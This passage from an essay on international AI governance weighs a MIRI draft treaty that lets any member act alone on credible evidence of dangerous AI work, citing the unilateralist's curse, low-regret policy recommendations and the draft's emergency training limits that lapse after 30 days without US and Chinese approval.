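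Nobody can show which leader is right, which is a strong reason not to let each state decide alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg point out that when any one of several parties can act, the one that most overestimates the benefits is likely to act. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states independently had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmless project to be fatal, there would be a 37% chance that at least one attacked it. MIRI's draft runs this risk by letting any member act alone on credible evidence.

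Milder measures are easier to justify across the range of estimates, especially if they can be reversed. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, write that regulating too much could forfeit AI's benefits, while regulating too little could be disastrous. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of slowing AI down outweigh the drawbacks. They would develop verification technology and define thresholds now, but push companies away from the riskiest research only if AI crosses a threshold.

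MIRI's draft has a similar safeguard for emergencies. The head of its technical body could tighten the training limits immediately if delay seemed dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The draft sets no such time limit on the research bans, which would probably have to last for decades.
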